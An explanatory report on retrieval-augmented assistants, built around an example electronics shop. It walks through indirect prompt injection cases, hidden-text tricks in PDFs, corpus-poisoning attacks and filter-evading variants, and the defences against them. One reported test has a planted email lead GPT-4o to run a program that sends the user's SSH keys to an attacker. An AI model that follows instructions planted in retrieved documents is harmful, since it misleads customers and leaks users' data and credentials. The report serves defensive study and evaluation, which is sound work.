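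To test real models, the researchers built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a fictional person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?" Every question has exactly two correct documents. These always describe two people from the same group of 46, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents. The scores are recall, the share of correct documents that appear among the top results.

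| Method | Top 100 of 50,000 | Top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (several embeddings per document) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embed | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embed | 4.8% | 19.0% |

The last four use one embedding per document, the usual method in connectors. Even when it could return 100 documents, the best of them missed four-fifths of the correct ones.

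The theorem does not fully explain these scores. In the experiment without text, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents, while the models in the table use 3,072 or 4,096. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that this points to other weaknesses in the models. They also tested whether the scores were low only because the questions were unfamiliar. Training a model on similar questions raised its recall in the top 10 from almost zero to no more than 2.8%. Training it on the test questions raised recall to nearly 100%, so it could memorise the pairs but did not learn to generalise to new ones.

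LIMIT is an extreme case by design. The shop is more likely to run into the problem when it searches its old emails with a question that combines topics, such as "Which customers complained about both a late delivery and a faulty charger?" "How long do I have to return a laptop?" concerns only one topic, and the few chunks that answer it resemble each other. Ordinary benchmark scores are a poor guide to this problem. Of the six single-embedding models that Weller and colleagues compared, Qwen3 Embed had the highest score on BEIR, a standard retrieval benchmark, and the second-lowest on LIMIT.

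### Gains from keyword search and reranking

Keyword search does well on LIMIT because the question and the document use the same word. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3 Embed's by 38.9%. BM25 then did worse than most of the embedding models. The two methods fail on different questions, so combining them is sensible, but Weller and colleagues left testing this to future work.

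One test was close to reranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model from 2025, received all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt and matched every question to the right documents. The best single-embedding model had found 54.3% of those documents.

In a large collection, the first search limits how much a reranker can help. If a reranker received Promptriever's top 100 from the 50,000 documents, it could find at most 18.9% of the correct ones. With BM25's top 100, it could find up to 93.6%. A shop with a reranker should therefore first check how often the right chunk is among the candidates.

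### Wrong answers from the right passages

A model can give a wrong answer even when it is supplied with the right text. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, the five models got between 8% and 18% of the harmless questions wrong even when the documents contained the answers. A test can also mark a model wrong for correctly replying that the documents have no answer, as happened in the comparison by Hamilton and colleagues.

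Any test of a remedy should count wrong answers separately from abstentions. *Sufficient Context* (2024) does this by sorting replies into correct, abstaining and hallucinated. A support assistant that says "I can't find that in our policies" has failed the customer, but less badly than one that invents a returns period.

Separating refusals from wrong answers also changes the meaning of an older result. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested how well eleven models could extract answers to 445 harmless questions, each supplied with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate, at 77.8%. Gemma-7B, a small Google model, was the least accurate. It answered 42.5% of the questions correctly, refused 22.2% and got the other 35.3% wrong. Llama-2-7B almost never refused, and about 34% of its replies were wrong. Gemma therefore refused far more often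 than Llama and gave fewer correct answers, without making fewer errors. Abstaining helps only on questions a model would otherwise get wrong, and a developer has to measure both refusals and wrong answers to know whether it does.

Citations let a customer or an employee check where "14 days" came from, but an accurate citation can still point to last year's handbook. The citation software can also be at fault. Until the August 2026 release, the passages in LlamaIndex's citation tool did not each have their own id and position, which made it harder to trace a claim to the exact text.

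### How retrieval can weaken refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making malware. An and colleagues found that retrieval can undo part of this training even when the documents are harmless. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first with no documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval.

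| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents had the stronger effect but appeared in only 5.3% of the retrieved sets, so about 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed documents that the researchers had classed as safe. Gemma-7B's low figures are less reassuring because it also often refused harmless questions.

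An and colleagues found two patterns in a sample of the unsafe answers. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, such as by turning a passage about police tracking of vehicles into advice on avoiding it. At other times it added dangerous details from its own training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful questions asked without documents, but doesn't carry over to requests to summarise sources because those look too different. A single retrieved document could change a model's behaviour, and adding more made unsafe answers more likely.

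Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested this explanation by controlling which documents the model saw. They used 346 harmful questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated from Wikipedia articles, a balanced selection from 987. They asked each question in four ways: with no documents, with the article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with unrelated harmless articles. The unrelated articles produced the safest behaviour in all five models, though they should have weakened refusals if length alone were the cause.

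Given articles on the same topic, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 gave unsafe answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4 gave them slightly more often, and Qwen 2.5 clearly more often. Every model gave unsafe answers more often with the article that contained the answer. Llama 3.1 gave the correct harmful answer 6.4% of the time without documents and 41.3% of the time with that article in the prompt.

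These results support only part of An and colleagues' account. Harmless text on a dangerous topic seems to weaken some models' refusals, but a document that contains the answer is the larger and more consistent danger. The two studies may also differ in what they count as safe. An and colleagues classed a document as unsafe only if two AI judges agreed, so some of their "safe" paragraphs may have held useful pieces of an answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser removed the article that contained the answer.

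A low rate of unsafe answers can also be misleading. When asked about explosives, a model that has only articles about birds and gardens may reply that the documents do not cover the topic. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish this from unwillingness to help, because the same model might answer if it had a relevant file.

Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms, and the five models they tested have at most 14 billion parameters. Safe documents barely affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the weakness is avoidable. But a model's refusals without documents don't reliably predict its refusals with them. Qwen 2.5 ranked third of five for safety on its own and last when the prompt contained the answer. The shop should therefore test its assistant's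 refusals with the connectors on, using the documents that customers' questions will retrieve.

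## Instructions hidden in documents, from the first demonstrations in 2023

The errors described so far need no attacker, but people can also cause errors on purpose. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone who never speaks to a model can direct it by writing on a page that it later reads. The paper named this attack indirect prompt injection. Most earlier research on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing, who might talk a chatbot into ignoring its developer's rules, but mostly within their own conversation. With indirect injection, a stranger's email to the electronics shop could change what the assistant tells other customers.

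### The first demonstrations

In Greshake and colleagues' threat model, the attacker puts instructions where an assistant is likely to fetch them, such as a web page, email, public code repository or document collection. The attacker has no access to the model or the victim's conversation. When the victim asks an ordinary question, the software retrieves the text, and the model may follow the instructions in it.

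The main real-world target in "Not What You've Signed Up For" (2023) was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. To avoid planting anything on the public web, the researchers opened local pages in Microsoft's Edge browser, where a sidebar let Bing Chat read the current page. They hid the instructions in HTML comments, which browsers do not display. In one test, a researcher posing as a journalist asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the journalist's work and name, and finally urged the journalist to follow a link with the name encoded in it. The hidden instructions set the goal but suggested no methods of persuasion. At the time, Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed instructions meant to override its rules, but it accepted such instructions from a page.

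The researchers also built mock applications with simulated tools. An email assistant read a planted message and forwarded it to the user's contacts, whose own assistants could read it and do the same, much like a computer worm. Another assistant saved planted text in its long-term memory and followed it again in a new session when the user asked it to recall their last conversation. An attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, worked in small examples but much less well inside larger programs.

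Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in 2023 what planted texts could do, but they did not measure how often the attacks succeeded. They did report that the texts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes.

### Plugins that triggered other plugins

In 2023 ChatGPT gained plugins, an early form of live connector. The security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that text fetched by one plugin could trigger another. In *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red, a user has ChatGPT open a web page, and text on that page makes it start a flight search through Expedia's plugin. A Tom's Hardware journalist reproduced this for *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* by adding a request for flights from Seattle to Hawaii to the end of a copied article. ChatGPT summarised the article correctly, then began planning the trip.

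Rehberger's next example was more harmful than an unwanted flight search. It used the plugin for Zapier, an automation service that let ChatGPT read a user's email, Google Drive and Slack. Text on a web page led ChatGPT to fetch the user's latest email through Zapier, summarise it and add the summary to a web address on the attacker's server. ChatGPT then opened that address with its browsing plugin, which sent the summary to the attacker. The developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote on May 19 that this was the first working theft of private data through ChatGPT plugins he had seen.

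One plugin was allowed to open web pages and the other to read the user's mail, and neither exceeded its permissions. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The danger came from combining the plugins, so checking each one's permissions separately would not have revealed it.

Zapier responded by requiring an authenticated confirmation from the user. Rehberger stressed that authentication mattered because planted text could otherwise have made ChatGPT click a confirmation link in the chat. Other plugins were slower to change. Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* found that 51 of 445 approved plugins used OAuth, the usual way of granting a program access to an account. OpenAI said in its rules that it would reject plugins that acted without asking the user, but Rehberger found several vulnerable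 ones in the store. According to Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, OpenAI withdrew Chat with Code after a user reported that ChatGPT had posted a GitHub issue unprompted, apparently by accident.

### Why a model follows text from a page

The model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the retrieved chunks as one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where the developer's rules end and the user's message begins, but these markers are part of the same sequence. The model computes its reply from the whole sequence, so a sentence in a retrieved email from a stranger can affect the reply just as the developer's rules can.

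Developers also train assistants to follow instructions, to make them useful. A model can learn to give more weight to the developer's rules than to a retrieved document, but nothing in the sequence enforces this learned tendency. Database software solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that a customer's name is never run as a command. Language models have no equivalent; as Greshake and colleagues write, "the data and instruction modalities are not disentangled". Retrieval adds to the problem, according to *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), because the software inserts documents automatically and the model may treat them as trusted context.

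Telling a model to ignore instructions in documents does not always stop it from following them. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, included such a rule in every prompt when testing small and mid-sized open models. Without other defences, the models still followed the planted instructions in about a quarter of cases. The model receives the rule as more text in the same sequence and has to weigh it against the rest.

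### One email, from inbox to answer

Suppose a stranger emails the shop to complain about a slow laptop return. Most of the message is ordinary, but one sentence tells any AI system that reads it to send customers to a website the stranger controls for their returns labels.

The shop's reader copies the email into a document without checking its content. The message is about 150 tokens long and fits easily into one chunk, so the planted sentence stays together with the complaint. The chunk's embedding mostly reflects the complaint and therefore lies close to other text about returning laptops.

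A week later, another customer asks how to send back a laptop. With k = 2, the retriever might pick the handbook's rule and the stranger's email. (An attacker must first get the planted text retrieved, which the next section covers.) LlamaIndex's default instruction to answer only from the retrieved context then helps the attacker, because it directs the model to rely on the email.

If the model follows the planted sentence, it replies that the customer has 14 days and can get a label from the stranger's website. The correct returns period makes the false web address more believable. This can happen without the customer seeing the email or the stranger talking to the assistant. The email also stays in the index, so the next customer who asks can get the same reply.

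A strong model may well ignore the sentence. An employee who reads the email may also notice it and delete the message, which gives an attacker a reason to hide the sentence from people.

### Text that only software reads

A PDF file stores the instructions for drawing letters separately from the information that software uses to recover the text. This separation helps with search and with screen readers for blind people, but the PDF standard does not require the two to match, so the text that software extracts can differ from what a person sees on the page.

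*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists many ways to hide text in PDFs and web pages. The most common is to give the text the same colour as its background. Someone can also make the text tiny or transparent, cover it with a picture, place it outside the visible page or put it in a layer that is switched off. Web pages can also contain hidden text in places such as HTML comments and descriptions written for screen readers. Metadata can carry hidden text too, because it stays with each chunk.

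In some attacks, the text that software extracts differs from what people see on the page. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes altered fonts that display a harmless copyright notice while the underlying characters spell out an instruction. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found cases where every word is visible but the software reads a table's columns in the wrong order. An attacker could use this to match a product with another product's price.

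People already use hidden text outside the laboratory. Murray traces the practice to March 2023, when Mark Riedl put white text on his own web page and got Bing to give false information about him. Murray later collected 113 real documents with hidden prompts, including 65 CVs and 42 academic preprints. Almost all the CVs contained instructions to recommend hiring the candidate, or something similar. Some of the other prompts were defensive. One preprint, for example, contained an instruction for AI reviewers to include a particular phrase, so that its authors could tell whether a reviewer had used a language model. Murray found most of the documents by searching for typical wording, so the collection does not show how common hidden prompts are.

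### How often hidden text gets through

*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, July 2025) is the most direct test of data loaders, the software that extracts text from documents. The researchers applied 19 techniques for hiding or distorting content to Word, HTML and PDF files, and succeeded against five popular loaders in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. This figure measures how often the manipulations survived text extraction, not how often a model then followed hidden instructions. The researchers also reported high success rates on six complete systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants.

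In *Human-Imperceptible Retrieval Poisoning Attacks in LLM-Powered Applications*, Zhang, Go and colleagues (2024) studied LangChain's public code to learn how it extracts text, where it splits the text and how it words its prompts. They then hid short strings in 30 documents, mainly installation instructions and medication guides, placing them close enough to the key facts to end up in the same chunk. Instead of writing readable instructions, they used a program to adjust the strings token by token until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as a false download link.

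When Zhang and colleagues tested the strings directly on three open models, they worked 88.33% of the time. In ChatChat, a real application built with LangChain, 26 of the 30 strings reached the model and 20 produced the wrong answer. When the researchers switched to a very different prompt template, only 56.56% of the successful strings still worked. The attack therefore depends partly on knowing the target's setup, which is easier to learn if the application uses a library's default template.

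In more recent tests, Liu and Ming made PDFs with 25 kinds of mismatch between the visible page and the extracted text, and ran them through 16 PDF tools. LlamaParse, LlamaIndex's PDF service, passed on the wrong text in 10 of the 25 cases, the fewest of the six text-extraction tools. Docling did so in 18 and PyPDF in 20. Liu and Ming then sent similar files to seven commercial AI services and counted a mismatch if it changed the answer in at least one of ten attempts. The totals ranged from 12 for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4. In 1,260 control runs without the mismatches, no model gave the false answer.

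Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ widely in ability, but the same 15 mismatches affected all three, presumably because they share software for reading PDFs. These tests planted false statements instead of commands. Training a model to refuse commands in documents would not necessarily stop it from accepting a hidden false statement, such as a line giving customers 60 days to return a laptop.

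### Cleaning documents as they load

The simplest defense is to delete invisible text before indexing. Guo and Wei tested this defense on 6,200 pages in the style of social media, with instructions hidden in five kinds of places. The table gives attack success rates, counted per question.

| Hiding place | No cleaning | Invisible text removed | Characters normalised | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
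| Hidden passages | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text placed off-screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Screen-reader labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Removing invisible text cut the first three rates by more than half and added only 3.1% to the running time. It had almost no effect on screen-reader labels or zero-width characters.

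Normalising deletes the zero-width characters and replaces unusual characters with standard ones. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested the same kind of cleaning as a way to protect software that detects AI-written text. The cleaning restored 97% of documents exactly after an attack with zero-width characters. The other 3% differed only because it had also changed unusual characters in the originals. Such changes can matter to a shop, since the standard method turns "m²" into "m2". Replacing Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones would also damage emails from customers who write in Russian.

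"All defences" in the table adds a rule about citing sources, discussed below. Even with all the defences, when a question brought up a page with a planted instruction, the models followed it about 4.7% of the time. On 2,350 pages from real websites, with instructions reworded to get past the defences, the rate was 5.4%, compared with 28.9% without defences.

Filters also miss hiding methods that their designers did not plan for. OpenDataLoader, a PDF tool with built-in protection against hidden prompts, still passed on the wrong text in 11 of Liu and Ming's 25 cases. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 appeared to be protected by a filter that removed whole hidden paragraphs, but a few hidden characters at the end of a visible line often got through, and a few characters are enough to change a price or an order number.

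It is best to check for hidden text before extraction, because a white sentence looks like any other once a PDF is plain text. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) found that PromptGuard, a model that detects prompt injections, missed many of them when it received only the extracted text. Their own detector also used the file's structure and correctly classified 95.9% of 1,946 test PDFs, half of which contained injections. All the files were one-page documents generated by a program, and they warn that the result may not carry over to real files or new hiding methods.

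### Reading the page as an image

A system can avoid a PDF's text layer by turning each page into an image and reading the words from that, so text that does not appear on the page cannot reach the model. Gemini's web chat seemed to work this way in Liu and Ming's tests. None of the 25 mismatches affected its answers, whereas 12 did through Google's developer interface.

This protection depended on the length of the file. Liu and Ming added harmless pages before the one with the attack. The attacks still failed at 40 and 80 pages, but 21 of the 25 succeeded at 120. The service had probably switched to extracting text to save money, and it showed the user no notice of the change. A shop that relies on image reading should test it with its longest files.

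Murray's PhantomLint uses images only as a check. It looks for passages that resemble prompts, reads the same part of the page as an image, and raises an alarm if the words are missing from the image. It detected the hidden prompts in all 113 of Murray's documents and raised three false alarms on 3,257 conference papers. The perfect detection rate somewhat overstates its accuracy, because PhantomLint compares text with a list of ten typical phrases, and Murray had found most of the documents by searching for similar ones. A hidden false price, or one of Zhang and colleagues' unreadable strings, would probably not resemble anything on the list.

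The check is also slow, at about 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, so 10,000 files of similar length would take nearly eight days. Liu and Ming built a scanner that instead searches the file for suspicious structures. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per PDF but detects only mismatches that its rules describe.

Reading images also has weaknesses. Software can sometimes read nearly white text on a white page that a person would miss, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before reading them. Greshake and colleagues had some success steering a small model with instructions inside a picture.

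### Instructions in plain view

Murray also collected six documents with visible prompts, and PhantomLint flagged none of them, as intended, because it detects differences between the page and the extracted text. The other cleaning methods don't remove visible instructions either. A filter for invisible text leaves them in place, normalising doesn't change ordinary letters, and an image of the page still shows the instruction.

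Deleting everything that sounds like an instruction would not work either. The shop's handbook is full of sentences such as "Send the laptop in its original box", which the assistant needs. Murray's paper quotes many prompts to explain them, and a filter that looked only at wording would flag it as an attack. The sentence in the stranger's email is dangerous because its author has no right to direct the assistant, and the wording alone does not show this.

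Labelling each passage with its source supplies some of the missing information. In Guo and Wei's version, every sentence of an answer must cite a retrieved passage, and the system rewrites any sentence that does not. Of the measures they compared, this worked best against visible commands, which succeeded 78% less often than without defences. But visible commands still made up 49% of the attacks that got past the defences. Even with this rule, the assistant could give the stranger's website and correctly cite the stranger's email as the source.

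The shop can use source labels more strictly by applying the metadata filter described earlier, so that policy questions are answered only from the handbook. This would stop the attack in the example, because the email would never enter the prompt. The filter does not help when a user asks about the emails themselves, such as by requesting a summary of the day's complaints.

Even a legitimate source can contain instructions that serve its author. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5 assistant help simulated users choose among three options. The provider of one option could add text about it but could not see the users' private information or change any facts. The added text told the assistant to favour that option and to justify it using what it knew about the user. The share of users who chose the option rose by an average of 77.4 percentage points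 in one test environment, and by 47.0 and 33.7 points in the other two. Wang and colleagues point out that permission to publish content does not include authority to direct someone else's agent. A supplier with access to the shop's drive could put similar text in its price list, where the shop expects the supplier to describe its laptops.

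## Getting hostile text retrieved: poisoned collections since 2024

Getting text into a collection is often easy. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists Wikipedia edits and manipulated search results as ways into public collections, and company wikis, shared documents and imported third-party material as ways into private ones. But a planted passage has an effect only if it ranks among the top k chunks for somebody's question, and the shop's genuine documents on laptop returns already match questions about laptop returns well. In the 2023 tests on Bing Chat, the researchers had opened the planted page themselves, so it didn't have to outrank other documents.

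In the earlier example, a planted chunk needs a score above 0.80 to be retrieved when k = 2. For the question at (0.8, 0.6), chunk A on return periods scored 0.96 and chunk B on packing scored 0.80. A planted chunk D with the same embedding as the question would score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.00, so the retriever would pass D and A to the model and leave out B. The genuine rule in A would still be in the prompt, so the model's answer could follow either A or D. A second planted chunk with a score above 0.96 would push out A as well.

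### The two conditions for poisoning

The two conditions for poisoning mentioned at the start of this report come from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The system must retrieve the planted text, and the text must change the answer. In the paper, a text meets the second condition if it leads the model to the attacker's answer when it is the model's only context.

Each planted text in their attack had one part for each condition. In the simpler version, the first part was the question itself, because a question's own wording is the closest match to it. The second part was a false passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4. The attacker could not see the collection, the retriever or the model that wrote the answers.

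Zou and colleagues planted five such texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 questions from the Natural Questions (NQ) benchmark. The rate was 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions often need facts from several passages, and 91% on MS MARCO, a set of web searches.

The setup favoured the attacker because the retriever passed five texts to the model for each question and the attacker had planted five. On NQ, about 96% of the passages in the prompt were planted. The researchers also tested simpler texts, again planting five per question.

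| Planted text | Retrieved, NQ | Attack success, NQ | Retrieved, HotpotQA | Attack success, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| A false passage alone | 48% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| An instruction that includes the question | 73% | 62% | 99% | 93% |
| The question and a false passage | 96% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

The retriever always returned text containing only the question, but that text almost never changed the answer. False passages worked well even without the question placed before them. A false statement about laptop returns shares its topic with the customer's question, so their embeddings are close without any tuning.

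Unlike a false returns policy, a planted instruction to forward mail or run a program has nothing to do with laptop returns, so an attacker has to do something more to get it retrieved. A filter can also recognise the instruction more easily, because a false policy can look exactly like a real one.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) covers the case where a legitimate chunk with the correct answer stays in the prompt. The planted text includes that answer but describes it as outdated, which is plausible in any collection that contains old rules.

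Retrieving planted text does not guarantee that an attack succeeds. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, describes attacks on a question-answering system for UK building regulations. The retriever returned the planted text every time, even with only one planted passage per question. But with five passages per question, the attack succeeded on only 33 of 150 questions, or 22%. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value and none of the correct ones. The wrong answers were hard to recognise from their tone. Accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points under attack, while the share of strongly assertive answers fell by only 4.3 points.

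### Instructions tuned for retrieval

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested whether a planted instruction would be retrieved without help. They used 11 collections from the BEIR benchmark, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, with 100 ordinary questions for each. For every question they planted one text telling the model to answer "Yes" whatever the user had asked. The retriever never ranked this text in the top five in any collection. This evidence supports the objection that planted text will not be retrieved, but only for ordinary instructions.

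The researchers then added a few words to the instruction, chosen to bring the embedding of the whole text closer to the question's. This works because a chunk has a single embedding, so the instruction and the added words are retrieved together. In one test, the addition raised the similarity between a question and unrelated text from about −0.1 to as much as 0.76. The attacker must be able to submit text to the embedding model, but does not need to see the model's internals or the collection. Tuning a text for one question cost $0.21 with OpenAI's small embedding model and $0.76 with the most expensive model tested.

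With five to ten added tokens, the retriever returned the planted text almost every time in seven of the 11 collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna (a collection of arguments) were harder, and with around 15 added tokens the retriever typically returned the planted text more than 80% of the time. The tests covered all 11 collections with one embedding model, and eight embedding models on one collection of financial questions, so most combinations remain untested.

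A large collection gave no more protection than a small one. The attack's success depended on the score of the fifth-best legitimate document, the equivalent of chunk B's 0.80 in the shop's example. On MS MARCO, this score averaged about 0.82 for questions where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. The shop is therefore most exposed on questions that its own documents barely cover.

The attack also works better when the attacker knows which embedding model the system uses. Text tuned on a small Qwen model reached the top five only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's model. Text tuned on OpenAI's model reached the top five 74% of the time, on average, when the system used other embedding models. The model is easier to guess if the system keeps its software library's default. Chang and colleagues did not test hybrid search or reranking, and they acknowledge that either might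 weaken the attack.

### One email and a set of keys

The same researchers also tested whether a model would act on the retrieved text. They used real emails from the energy company Enron and ten questions a user might ask about them, such as how the company confirmed deals with brokers. For each question, they planted one email with instructions for the assistant to run a program that would send an attacker the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers.

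GPT-4o ran the program in 80% of trials when several agents shared the work ("over 80%" in the abstract by Chang and colleagues), compared with between 2% and 4% when a single agent did everything. The agent running the code never saw the planted email or the user's question. The researchers suggest that it treated the request as legitimate because it came from another agent.

The attack in this test could also succeed without text tuned for retrieval. When the planted email simply began with the user's question, the retriever returned it every time, and GPT-4o then ran the program in 56% of trials. Tuning mattered more in another test, where the planted email told the assistant to spread a phishing link. The tuned email reached the top five results 100% of the time, but the email that began with the question did so only 56% of the time.

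GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations behind OpenAI's current models. The finding about retrieval probably applies to current systems better than the one about obedience, because retrieval depends on the embedding model and not on the model that writes the answer. The larger embedding models in the comparison were no safer than the small ones, and companies have a reason to keep old embedding models, since switching means embedding the whole collection again. GPT-4o's 80% rate does not show whether a current model would run the program, and even that rate depended heavily on how the developers had divided the work between agents.

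### Does splitting break up planted text?

A splitter may cut a planted text in two, so that the words matching the question end up in one chunk and the false claim in another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that this greatly weakened earlier attacks, which researchers had often tested on documents too short to need splitting.

The protection from chunking depends on chunk size and overlap. LlamaIndex's default overlap will usually keep a short planted text whole in at least one chunk. Hu and colleagues used 128-token chunks, which gave the most accurate answers on their data and were more likely to split a planted text.

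They responded by training a small language model to write planted texts in which at least one piece still works wherever the text is split. The texts averaged 31 words. In a test with questions about Harry Potter, one planted text per question made Llama 3 8B give the chosen wrong answer 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the best earlier attack.

When users worded their questions differently from what the attacker had expected, Confundo's success rate fell by 7%, while the rates of earlier attacks fell by a further 40% to 50%. A reranker reduced Confundo's success rate only to 78%. The retriever returned the planted text almost every time, even with keyword search or hybrid search, which Chang and colleagues had not tested. But Confundo plants false statements, not commands, so its results do not show that hybrid search would let through an unrelated instruction.

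All these attackers knew roughly what users would ask. This is easy to guess for a shop, where customers will ask about returns. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* describes an attack that does not require knowing what users will ask.

### Filters, and attacks designed to pass them

Copying the question into a planted text helps it rank highly but also makes it conspicuous, since legitimate documents rarely contain a customer's full question. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a simple filter that removes any retrieved passage with wording very close to the question. With this filter in place, three earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG, succeeded less than 12% of the time.

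Planted texts for the same question also tend to resemble each other more than legitimate ones do. *GuardRAG* (2026) therefore groups retrieved passages by meaning and removes suspicious clusters. TrustRAG, an earlier filter, also looks for tight clusters, and it removes passages that conflict with what the model learned in training.

CamoDocs avoids both signs. Its planted documents leave out the question and mix the false claim with harmless text on the same topic. The attacker also changes some of the harmless words to move the documents' embeddings further apart. Jung and colleagues planted ten documents per question and tested the attack against seven defences. The table gives attack success rates on HotpotQA, including for two commercial models.

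| Defence | PoisonedRAG, GPT-5.4-mini | CamoDocs, GPT-5.4-mini | CamoDocs, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing passages that repeat the question | 9.2% | 75.5% | 72.2% |
| Answering from passages separately, then voting | 60.4% | 69.4% | 63.7% |
| RobustRAG | 52.4% | 61.3% | 56.2% |
| Removing outlying embeddings | 62.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% |
| Filtering with a language model | 62.8% | 70.0% | 67.7% |
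| Reranking | 61.3% | 56.8% | 45.3% |
| TrustRAG | 5.6% | 23.9% | 8.3% |

These are small commercial models, but they are much newer than GPT-4o, and they still gave the wrong answer more than half the time under most of the defences. The attack worked best on HotpotQA. On MS MARCO, CamoDocs had an average success rate of about 25% across three open models, compared with 43% to 45% for PoisonedRAG. Leaving out the question makes a text harder to filter but also harder to retrieve. CamoDocs' average on HotpotQA also fell, from 61% to 41%, when the embedding model was OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which LlamaIndex still uses by default.

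TrustRAG was the strongest defence in the table, but it can remove most of the genuine evidence. Without any attack, Jung and colleagues tested it on NeoQA, a benchmark about invented events that no model could have learned about in training. It deleted 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. On HotpotQA it deleted 13%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. The loss was smaller partly because of what the model had learned in training, since it could answer 37% of the HotpotQA questions with no documents. The shop's returns policy is more like NeoQA, because the model has no other source for it.

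Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, instead split the falsehood between two passages. In the shop example, one passage might give a 60-day returns period for "premium electronics", and the other might state that all laptops belong to that category. Neither passage contains the false rule on laptops, so a filter that checks one passage at a time has little to detect, but a model that reads both can infer the rule.

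With two planted passages among ten, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the false answer to 88% of the NQ questions. The false logic was only part of the reason, because the attack also added short labels that made the passages look authoritative. Without the labels, the rate was 42%. To choose them, the attacker had to send trial questions to the system and see the replies, which a public support assistant allows.

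Zhang and colleagues tested five filters on three datasets. RAGDefender worked best on two of them, reducing the rate to 28.9% on NQ and 42.3% on MS MARCO. FilterRAG worked best on HotpotQA, reducing it to 15.3%. The weakest filter on NQ left the rate at 72.3%. The CamoDocs tests used seven other defences, so the results do not show which attack is harder to stop.

InceptionRAG worked better on larger models, reaching 88% on Gemini but 46% on Llama 2 7B, presumably because the larger models were better at combining the two passages. A more capable model is not necessarily safer if it is instructed to reason only from the retrieved text.

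### Screening pages before the model reads them

Defenders can also check each retrieved page before it enters the prompt. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a filter for pages that carry planted instructions. It scores each of the 100 best matches for a question on relevance, signs of search manipulation (such as repeated keywords) and resemblance to an instruction. It withholds pages with a high combined score and fills the ten places in the prompt with the next-best pages.

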